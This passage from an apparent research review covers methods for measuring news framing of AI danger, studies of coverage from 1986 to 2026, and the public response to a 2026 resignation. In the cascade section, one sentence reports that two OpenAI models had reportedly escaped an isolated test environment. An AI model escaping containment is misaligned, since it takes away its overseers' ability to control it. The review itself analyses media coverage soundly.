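If the model is poor, this estimate can be worse than hand coding alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves that by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get, down to zero if they are useless. The next table compares the methods when the model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the true share is 5 percent. It assumes 10,000 machine-labelled articles and another 500 labelled both by machine and by hand, and uses the formulas for each method from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

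| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 points |
| Hand codes alone, ignoring the software | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 1.6 points |

Two of the three corrections do worse than using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found the same problem when they tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat the human labels alone, although a model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

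Lee and colleagues stress that Rogan-Gladen still works when alarmed articles are more common in the hand-coded sample than in the corpus, provided the error rates are the same in both. It therefore suits an old sample that someone filled with alarmed articles without recording each article's probability of selection. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased estimate from such a sample, because the average error it subtracts depends on the share of alarmed articles. In the earlier example, the software overstated a true share of 5 percent by 3.75 points. Subtracting the same 3.75 points in the year when the true share was 10 percent gives 8.75 percent, which hides a quarter of the rise. For a new study, it is better to draw a random sample from each period and use PPI++ or design-based supervised learning.

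Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not find. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Those tests involved regressions with five unknowns, and estimating a single share takes fewer labels. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), which estimated how many articles in old American newspapers discussed politics, advises starting with a couple of hundred carefully labelled texts.

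All these margins are calculated as if the articles were independent, but news articles aren't. Fifty reports on one Senate hearing carry much less information than fifty reports on different subjects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by drawing whole papers at random, with all their reviews, 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. A framing study can draw whole news events or weeks in the same way.

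### When the human labels are wrong too

Every method so far assumes the hand-coded labels are correct. If student coders mistake deadpan jokes for warnings, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake. A majority vote helps only when coders make different mistakes, and an ambiguous column tends to mislead them all in the same way.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of correction. Two coders label a random sample of articles, and an expert then decides the label for a random subset of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's. The expert should see most of the articles on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, to catch errors that both coders make.

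In a simulation with realistic levels of noise, intervals based on the two coders' majority label contained the true share only 57 percent of the time, and the two-layer method raised this to 95 percent. Using only the expert's labels also gave valid intervals, but adding the coders' labels reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent in the main tests. This advantage disappeared when the coders were very unreliable and the expert saw few articles.

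The corrected trend still reflects the expert's own bias. If the expert labels every mention of extinction as alarmed, all those mentions will count as alarmed in the corrected trend. It would therefore be sensible to have two experts with different views on AI risk label the same cases, and to publish the trend under each expert's labels.

### Smoothing

Monthly shares jump around even after correction, so researchers often smooth them. One common method adds a fraction of each new month to a running figure:

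smoothed share = 0.8 × last month's smoothed share + 0.2 × this month's share

With these weights, the smoothed line is about as steady as an average of nine independent months, but it lags behind the true share, so a sudden change in coverage would look like a gradual shift in press attitudes. If the true share jumps from 10 to 20 percent and stays there, the line shows 12 percent in the first month, 14.9 in the third and 17.4 in the sixth.

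An average centred on each month can make coverage seem to change before the event that changed it. With a three-month window, the figure for October 2022 includes data from November, so a change in November would already affect the October figure. Charts should show the unsmoothed points alongside the smoothed line, and statistical tests should use the unsmoothed data.

### Testing for a break

A break test checks whether a series changed abruptly at some date. The researcher fits one model to the whole period, then fits separate models to the periods before and after the date, and tests whether the separate models improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

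A test for an abrupt break can give a false positive if its model leaves out a steady trend. Suppose the alarmed share rises by exactly 1 point a month for twelve months, from 1 to 12 percent. A test that compares one constant level with two finds a break in the middle, because two steps fit a slope much better than one flat line does. The test statistic is 31, and anything above about 5 counts as significant. Allowing for a steady trend on both sides removes the false break.

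Choosing the date of a shift after seeing the chart causes another error. If a researcher tries every month and reports the one with the largest jump, that jump will usually look large just by chance. Tests for an unknown date therefore use a higher threshold. For a single shift in the level of a long series, the usual threshold for the test statistic rises from about 3.8 to nearly 9. These tests also typically exclude the first and last 15 percent of the series as possible dates, because a few months of data can't establish a new level. A study that ends in late 2026 can't yet show whether the surge of extinction coverage that September was a lasting change or a spike.

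### Interrupted time series

When the date is known in advance, an interrupted time series estimates how far coverage departed from its earlier path:

share in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the event, else 0) + d × months since the event

Here a is the starting level, b the earlier monthly trend, c the immediate jump and d the change in the trend. Suppose the alarmed share starts at 10 percent and rises by 0.2 points a month for two years. A company then releases a new chatbot, the share jumps by 3 points, and the monthly rise increases to 0.3 points. The average for the year after the release is about 6 points higher than the average for the year before, but the old trend alone would have produced 2.4 of those points.

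Neighbouring months also resemble each other, since coverage of a scandal in March continues into April. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.5, then 36 months of data give about as precise an estimate of the average level as 12 independent months would. Software that doesn't account for this correlation reports margins of error that are far too narrow.

Even a well-estimated jump doesn't show what caused it. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread within weeks of AI company heads publicly calling for slower development. A jump in either period could have several causes, including a change in the corpus such as a new mix of outlets. Coverage can also lead to events like these, since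 people may sign a statement because coverage has already made the subject respectable.

Collecting more articles doesn't solve this, because there is still only one event. Studying many similar events, such as every major model release, helps more, as does studying one event that reached different countries at different times. Researchers can also run the same analysis on months when nothing notable happened. If 5 of 30 such months show a jump as large as the one after the event, that jump is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

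### Comparing AI coverage with other news

A rise in alarm about AI may only reflect gloomier news in general. Researchers can check for this using a comparison corpus from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman ran the most relevant test of this kind, though they compared regions rather than years.

The study began with articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024. GPT-4o listed three central topics for each article, and the 8,924 articles with AI among their topics became the AI corpus. For comparison, the study also sampled 1,000 articles per region that matched the search but were not about AI.

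GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then stated the moral of each story, reduced it to a few keywords, and labelled the sentiment. North American morals about AI featured words such as "skepticism", "greed" and "risk" unusually often, and "progress" and "collaboration" unusually seldom. Sentiment gave a different picture of how special AI was:

| Estimated share with negative sentiment | AI articles | Comparison articles |
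|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American outlets were more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but they were more negative in the comparison articles by a similar amount. Within North America, coverage of AI was less negative than coverage of the other subjects.

As described earlier, adjusting for sentiment cut the North American lead in cautionary morals about AI from 15.1 to 5.0 points. The adjusted lead stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out one newspaper at a time. After the adjustment, articles from China and India were still less cautionary than North American ones, but those from the Middle East no longer differed detectably.

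They conclude that a general negativity in North American news largely accounts for the cautionary stories about AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the numbers suggest, for three reasons:

- The printed sentiment prompts ask how the story represents AI, even though the comparison articles are not about AI. If the models followed the prompt, 40.8 percent describes passing mentions of AI, or a guess where there were none, and not the general tone of the news.
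- The adjustment may remove part of what it is meant to explain. An article that warns about AI will usually represent AI negatively because of the warning, so holding sentiment constant hides some of the caution.
- They calculated the gap in cautionary morals only for AI articles. The comparison corpus therefore can't show whether North American stories about, say, banking are just as cautionary.

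The study found that coverage of AI in politics, law and entertainment was more negative than coverage of AI in health care or finance, so a shift between those subjects could also change the average.

### Using a comparison corpus to measure change

The same design can test change over time if years take the place of regions. The researcher applies one codebook to articles about AI danger and to articles about other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear accidents, and subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. With invented figures:

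| Alarmed share | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI danger | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Articles on other dangers | 35% | 41% | +6 points |
| Difference | | | +4 points |

Alarm about AI rose by 10 points, but alarm about other dangers rose by 6. The remaining 4 points are specific to AI only if both kinds of alarm would otherwise have risen by the same amount. The researcher can't prove this, but can check whether they moved in parallel in earlier years. A new pandemic in 2026 would distort the comparison, so it is safer to use several other dangers and recalculate the result, leaving out one danger at a time.

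The comparison articles should come from the same outlets and sections as the AI articles but have nothing to do with AI. Piper and Pearman used articles that mention AI only in passing, which would work badly here because that group changes from year to year. The codebook described earlier needs little change, since its labels can apply to any danger.

This test needs many hand-coded articles. Each of the four shares in the table requires its own random sample, because the software may detect alarm about pandemics more accurately than alarm about AI. With 500 hand-coded articles per share and a margin of 2 points on each, the final difference has a margin of 4 points. The 4-point difference would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance even with 2,000 articles in total, and halving the margin would take about 8,000.

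## How the framing of AI danger has changed up to late 2026

Researchers have measured the framing of AI danger in different newspapers, with different labels and over different years. Their percentages can't be combined into a single trend, because a jump between two studies may only reflect a difference in their codebooks. It is safer to describe each period separately and note where each dataset ends.

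### From 1986 to 2018

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) has the longest series, drawn from more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. The researchers extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed.

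The share of the newspaper's articles about AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Yet the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew. Both findings can hold because the workers recorded outlook and specific concerns separately. For example, an article that is optimistic about AI in hospitals can also quote someone who fears where AI will lead.

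The tripling rests on very little text, however. Loss of control came up 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year on average. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern if only one of the three workers had ticked it, a rule they tested on a different concern, military uses of AI:

| Workers who had to tick the concern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 81% | 100% |
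| At least two | 100% | 59% |
| All three | 100% | 18% |

Recall is 100 percent by definition, because the researchers looked for military paragraphs only among those that at least one worker had ticked. If precision was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. In a year with five real mentions, two mistaken ticks would raise the figure by 40 percent. The category also covered scenarios like the one in the film *Ex Machina*, so film reviews may have contributed to the rise in 2015.

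Fast and Horvitz checked this trend by training a classifier on their labels and running it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control followed a similar path there, so the rise probably wasn't limited to one newspaper. The two series aren't independent, though, because Reddit users discuss what newspapers print.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, extended the record to 16 September 2018. Three graduate students coded 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, sampled from five newspapers' coverage from 2009 onward. *The New York Times* supplied about two-thirds of the pool, so this study overlaps with the earlier one more than the list of newspapers suggests.

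At least one benefit of AI appeared in 52.9 percent of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6 percent, though a breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies 48.9 and 47.1 percent. With 399 articles, neither gap is large enough to show that benefits were more common. The studies measured different things, so the contrast with the earlier ratio of two or three to one doesn't necessarily mean that coverage became much gloomier. If an article praises a product at length and mentions privacy once, Chuan and colleagues record both a benefit and a risk, while Fast and Horvitz would probably have classed it as optimistic.

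The students also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job loss and privacy scored higher than any of the benefits, while threats to human existence and AI that runs out of control scored low. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018, or from about 10 articles to about 38. The increase is too large to be sampling error, but most articles that raised ethics did so in passing, often in an opening or closing paragraph.

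### From 2020 to 2024: hype, drama or disappointment

The next studies appear to disagree about the mood of the coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found disappointment in three elite American newspapers. They counted articles in the ProQuest database from 2010 to 2024 and found little coverage before 2016, a peak in 2019, a decline and then a surge in 2023. But the 208 articles they coded for content all date from July 2021 to June 2022, so their findings about framing describe the year before ChatGPT, not the period from 2022 to 2024.

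In that year, 46 percent of the articles mainly stressed benefits and 37 percent mainly stressed costs. The most common cost, mentioned in 53 percent of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Fear of mass job losses appeared in five of the 208 articles, and the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence appeared in only a few. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints about broken ones, but the complaints were more common than the promises.

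Vicsek and colleagues define hype strictly, as extravagantly positive language combined with a rise in media attention. Whether attention rose depends on the baseline, because coverage in 2021–22 was well above its level in the early 2010s but below that of 2019. Alarm does not count because the language must be positive, so even a month of front-page predictions of extinction would not be hype under this definition. Other scholars would count both utopian and dystopian exaggeration.

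João Magalhães and Rik Smit, writing in *Digital Journalism*, also reject the idea that reporters simply hyped AI, but they found drama in the coverage rather than the disappointment that Vicsek and colleagues found. They examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. They presented governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling for power over the technology. Magalhães thinks this coverage still served the big technology companies, since readers who believe AI is inevitable have little reason to resist it.

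The dates explain much of the difference. The Digital Journalism study includes the ten months after ChatGPT's release, when the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction were published. The American content analysis stops five months before the release. *The New York Times* is the only newspaper in both studies, and its coverage could easily have been disappointed with AI in early 2022 and dramatic about it in 2023, in which case both studies are right. The methods also differ. Coding 208 articles shows how common a theme is, while an account of recurring discourses shows that it exists in several countries. For example, a comparison with nuclear weapons can recur in all three newspapers and still be rare in each.

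Looking beyond the elite American press, *From industry hype to emerging criticism* (2026) applied a topic model and dictionaries to nearly 7,000 articles published in four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023. As the title indicates, coverage shifted from industry hype towards criticism, but criticism includes much besides alarm, such as complaints about bias or the power of foreign companies.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, studied 836 English and 826 Spanish articles on big data and AI, the latest from July 2024. They used a topic model with 20 topics per language to help identify six broad narratives. One of these, "AI versus human", includes extinction and was about equally prominent in both languages. Technology leaders often voiced the threat. The study can't show whether such talk grew, because the researchers took at most 100 articles from each outlet and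 the search engines of the Spanish-language sites favoured recent stories.

| Study | Texts | Data end | Method | Main finding on framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *The New York Times* from 1986 | Mid-2016 | Online workers labelled paragraphs | Mostly optimistic, with growing fear of losing control |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers from 2009 | September 2018 | Hand coding of 399 articles | Benefits and risks about equally common |
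| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers from July 2021 | June 2022 | Hand coding of 208 articles | More disappointment than hype |
| University of Manchester | US, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 | September 2023 | Analysis of recurring discourses | Drama about an inevitable technology |
| *From industry hype to emerging criticism* | Four Chilean newspapers from 2008 | 2023 | Topic model and dictionaries | From hype towards criticism |
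| Paganoni and Becerra | 21 outlets in English and Spanish from October 2019 | July 2024 | Topic model and close reading | Extinction as part of "AI versus human" |

The best evidence of change in the months around ChatGPT's release is still the frame-semantic study by Ryazanov and colleagues, which found that danger-related frames became more common up to May 2023. Vicsek and colleagues cite it alongside a study of British headlines that also found more emphasis on risk, and a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant. These results may be compatible. If the positive share of coverage fell from 70 to 60 percent, for example, risk would have received more emphasis while most coverage remained positive.

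### Reported harms in 2025 and 2026

For the most recent years, the longest-running counts track harmful events rather than frames. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. The company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor receives the events that involve AI and classifies each as an incident if AI has caused harm, or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow.

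The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), published on 16 February, sorts media reports of AI incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the reports grew, some rose occasionally and some declined. The number of reports on a theme may have increased even if its share declined.

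The same caution applies to the total number of incidents. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk from January, reports that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI events. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, with a note that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. By Simon's count, AI came up in about a tenth of English-language news stories in 2025 and early 2026. As AI coverage grows, reports of harm can increase in number but still become a smaller share of it if stories about topics such as product launches and share prices increase faster.

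The kinds of harm reported in the AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, seem to have shifted. TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while harms from people's conversations with chatbots rose. Malicious use grew most, eightfold since 2022. The catalogue counts disinformation as malicious use rather than misinformation, which may explain part of the fall in misinformation.

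The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July 2026 describes its categories as editorial groupings that don't measure how often each harm occurred. Some of its entries came from a deliberate search for locally reported incidents, which can raise the count for the months when someone does such a search.

The OECD's monitor covers the autumn of 2026, but it measures that autumn's largest story poorly because it counts events rather than articles. The monitor may group a thousand articles about one resignation into a single event, which counts no more than a leaked song with a cloned voice that two websites reported.

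### The September 2026 episode

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. By the next morning in Europe, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said Coxon was correct. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account within days.

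Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then largely agreed with Coxon but set out how the company would keep developing AI, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

The story led the American evening news on ABC, NBC and CBS on 14 September, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla, who writes for the conservative site NewsBusters and calls the fears "hysterical", says ABC and NBC stressed the danger while CBS left viewers to decide. The claim that all three led with the story is easy to check and probably right. The contrast between the networks is one critic's judgement of a single evening's coverage, and a researcher would want two coders to read the transcripts without knowing which network each came from.

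Critics on the left were just as hostile. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), the technology writer Karl Bode argues that the press falsely told the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Bode also objects that Coxon offered no evidence and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, since much of the coverage repeated forecasts. But Coxon's opening post was about where the companies were heading, not whether today's software is conscious. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in *The Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) makes the milder complaint that the coverage gave readers too few answers.

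### Why the view counts are weak evidence

Much of the talk about a turning point relied on the number of views. These are the figures that Lichtenberg and paddo give:

| Resignation post | Reported views | Time of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million | By 10 September |
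| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million | By 13 September |

View counts only go up, so the comparison depends on the day someone checks them. Coxon had about 16 times as many views as Leike on 10 September and 28 times as many three days later.

View counts from different years are also hard to compare because X may have changed between May 2024 and September 2026 in how it ranks posts, who uses it and how many accounts are automated. It would be fairer to divide each post's views by all views on X that week, or to compare them with those of other widely shared posts from the same week. The most prominent early departure, Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in May 2023, has no view count because he explained it to *The New York Times*.

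A post's view count also doesn't measure how many people saw it or how many agreed with it. X can count the same account more than once, and people who share a post to ridicule it add to its views. Lichtenberg writes that over 100 million accounts on X were signalling a change in what politicians can say, which treats each view as a separate account and each account as a supporter.

Still, Coxon's posts were widely seen. The comparison with Sharma is the fairest of the three, since the posts are only seven months apart and the views were counted over nearly the same length of time. Lichtenberg's article appeared less than two days after Coxon's first post, and by then Coxon had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma had in roughly the same time. Changes at X are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But view counts don't measure how many people were persuaded, or even alarmed.

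### How a cascade could produce the surge

Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's argument was not new. More senior people had made it at least four times since 2023, most recently in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. If the argument was old, something else must explain the size of the response. One possible explanation is an availability cascade, a concept from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein.

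In September 2026, a claim about AI could have spread in a cascade without any new evidence about AI. A post happens to reach a large audience, perhaps because of the hour or because a few large accounts share it. Reporters then cover it because so many people have seen it. Readers who see the claim on X, in a newspaper and on the evening news may take these for three separate confirmations, although all three trace back to the same post. Politicians respond, which gives reporters a new story, and the claim circulates again.

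In a related effect, the information cascade, such agreement can provide little evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. People announce their verdicts in turn after hearing all the earlier ones, and they follow their own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people say "true", the third should too, even with a hint that points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The same goes for everyone after that, so the later verdicts reveal nothing about the later hints.

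The first two hints are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A crowd that forms this way is therefore right four times out of five, whether it has three members or 100 million. If the 100 million had pooled their hints, they would almost certainly have been right.

The real episode was only partly a cascade. Readers could reasonably treat Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence as evidence in its own right, because he works on the problem there. People also had events to react to. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from an isolated test environment before the July letter, and company heads were calling for slower development that same month.

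Lichtenberg's other explanation is that the public had become more receptive. Opposition to data centres was a national issue by 2026, whereas there was no such anger when Hinton gave his warning in 2023. That may be part of the explanation, but hardly anyone noticed when Sharma resigned, just as opinion was turning against data centres. The two explanations can also work together, because a cascade starts more easily among people who already distrust the industry.

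A corpus could help distinguish a cascade from a response to the events of the summer. Coders would record whether each alarmed speaker offers their own evidence or only points to Coxon, other coverage or the number of people who are worried. In a cascade, the share of speakers with their own evidence should drop quickly as the number of articles grows. If the events of the summer caused the rise in alarm, more of the articles should discuss those events, and the rise should have started before 8 September. Neither result would settle whether the warning is true.

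### Alarmed, dismissive and pragmatic framing

The evidence is strongest for changes in alarmed framing, but even that evidence mostly measures attention. Threats were the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, and their share was highest in 2018. Vicsek and colleagues coded elite American press coverage from 2021–22 and found that doom was a very minor part of it. Existential risk appears in about 3 percent of the AI articles in Allaham and colleagues' corpus, which ends in October 2024. Less than two years after that, existential risk was the lead story on the evening news.

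Extinction has therefore gone from a marginal topic in the coverage to a leading one, at least for some weeks. It is much less certain whether a larger share of articles about AI danger now expresses alarm, because a surge like this also brings rebuttals, explainers and reports on legislation. Answering that question would require labelled articles from before, during and after September 2026.

The long series reveal very little about dismissive framing because none of them has a label for it. The closest label in Fast and Horvitz is the concern that AI isn't making enough progress, which peaked in 1988 and later declined. Someone might dismiss a danger on that ground, but the workers ticked the label whether or not the paragraph mentioned a danger. Vicsek and colleagues note that "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from the articles they studied,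 and that writers who used the terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Dismissal may well have been the normal stance within that very small discussion.

By September 2026, dismissals of AI danger were easy to find on both the right and the left. Despite their political differences, Bonilla and Bode both argue that the panic helps the industry get laws that protect it. A version of this argument appeared in the press in 2022, when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell complained that companies profit from exaggerating what their systems are. The number of dismissive articles almost certainly rose in September 2026, because there were many more warnings to dismiss. A handful of columns is too few to show whether dismissive articles also made up a larger share of coverage, or whether their usual argument has changed from "it doesn't work" to "it serves the industry".

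Pragmatic framing is the least measured of the three, though it may be the most common. Politics and policy came up in 22.4 percent of Chuan and colleagues' articles in 2016 and 37.3 percent in 2018, which is the closest thing to a trend. Among the articles from 2021–22, 27 percent raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it counts a type of cost rather than a topic. Articles about policy also aren't necessarily pragmatic, since the writer may want a ban rather than an audit.

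Such counts miss how a danger is framed, as recent entries in the OECD monitor show. On 1 December 2026 it listed a British regulator's warning that banks should prepare contingency plans in case AI undermines their encryption, which is a pragmatic framing of a serious danger. On the same day it listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets. The monitor classes both as hazards, so each adds one to the total. Coders could make a first estimate of how much of the news about AI danger is pragmatic by taking a random sample of such entries from each month, reading the articles behind them and recording each speaker's stance.

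## Whether public opinion follows the coverage

Extinction was a minor subject in American coverage of AI in 2022, and it led the evening news in September 2026. If people get their views of AI from the news, repeated polls should show worry rising over the same years. Researchers can look for a connection by comparing trends in coverage and polls over time, by linking survey respondents to the news they probably saw, or by randomly assigning people to read different texts.

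### Three ways to connect texts with opinion

A researcher can match time series by charting the alarmed share of coverage next to the answers to a repeated poll question. The chart can show whether the two moved together and which moved first but, as in tests of agenda-setting, it can't show that one caused the other. Two series that rise for unrelated reasons will also correlate strongly, so comparing the changes between polls is better than comparing the levels. Polls are also scarce, and with four annual polls, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

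Stable poll results can be more informative than rising ones. If coverage becomes much more alarming and public opinion doesn't change, the coverage is unlikely to have had a large effect, unless something else pushed opinion the other way at the same time.

In linking, researchers ask individuals which outlets they use, measure what those outlets published, and estimate how much of it each person saw. If the same people answer several times, researchers can check whether those who saw more alarmed coverage changed their minds more than others did. This removes the influence of events that affect everyone equally. However, people choose their news, and someone who is growing uneasy about AI may turn to outlets with more alarmed coverage.

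Experiments can test whether coverage changes opinion by randomly assigning people to read different texts. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the texts must have caused the difference. But the result applies only to those texts and to people who agreed to read them, usually answering questions minutes later. It doesn't show how many people read such texts outside the experiment, or whether the effect lasts a week.

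Experiments on whether coverage changes opinion can take their texts from a corpus. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial that used mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests. The researchers collected every such article from a two-year period and drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none. A study of AI risk could do the same with articles that coders have already labelled, so that its results would reflect the effects of real coverage. A comparison between readers of alarmed and pragmatic articles would be harder to interpret, because the alarmed articles may also be shorter, more vivid or from different outlets.

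### News about ChatGPT and its Dutch readers

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study so far to link AI news content with survey answers. A moral panic is a short burst of intense, mostly negative debate that exaggerates a threat, and theorists have long assumed that the news media drive such panics. To test this for ChatGPT, the researchers collected 2,056 articles that Dutch newspapers and news sites published from January to October 2023, and surveyed the same people repeatedly. After quality checks, the sample was 1,212 people in January and February, falling to 750 by September and October.

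They estimated each person's exposure like this:

exposure = ln(sum over outlets of (days per week the person uses the outlet × the outlet's ChatGPT articles in the previous four weeks))

One person reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. If the newspaper has published 20 articles and the site 10, that person's exposure score is ln(5 × 20 + 2 × 10) = ln(120) ≈ 4.8. The logarithm stops a few very heavy news readers from dominating the results. To measure exposure to a particular tone, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's term by its score for that tone.

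The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 percent over the study, and people who saw more coverage learned of it sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 45 percent of people whose exposure to coverage was one standard deviation below the mean would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 54 percent of people one standard deviation above.

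Exposure did not detectably change what people thought of ChatGPT. People who saw more strongly worded coverage did not come to expect a larger effect on society, and those who saw more negative coverage did not come to expect a worse one. The estimated effect of negative coverage was −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. The basic form of agenda-setting predicts this pattern.

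Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic in either the news or the public. Attention to ChatGPT rose and then fell, the average tone of the articles stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences dropped. They also report that respondents' views became slightly more positive, but that depends on the starting point. These are the average answers of people who had heard of ChatGPT, on scales from 1 to 7:

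| 2023 | Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Society will get (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Views became gloomier in the spring, around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and had recovered by the autumn. The regression behind the reported trend requires an earlier answer from each person, so it starts at the low point in March and April and misses the decline that came before. These changes are small, though, and may be partly due to each new average including people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

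The exposure measure is also rough. People described their news habits once, so the researchers know which newspapers they read but not which articles. Errors of this kind usually make real effects look smaller, although they did not hide the effect on awareness. More seriously, as the researchers acknowledge, the coverage never turned into a panic, so the study can't show how a press panic would affect readers. The study also covers all news about ChatGPT, much of which has nothing to do with danger.

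Other influences may matter more than the news. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI best, followed by how people cope with a perceived threat from AI, then media use, then knowledge. A single survey can't show which of these developed first, but the ranking is another reason not to expect opinion to track coverage closely.

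### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Lennard and other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

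Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

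The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
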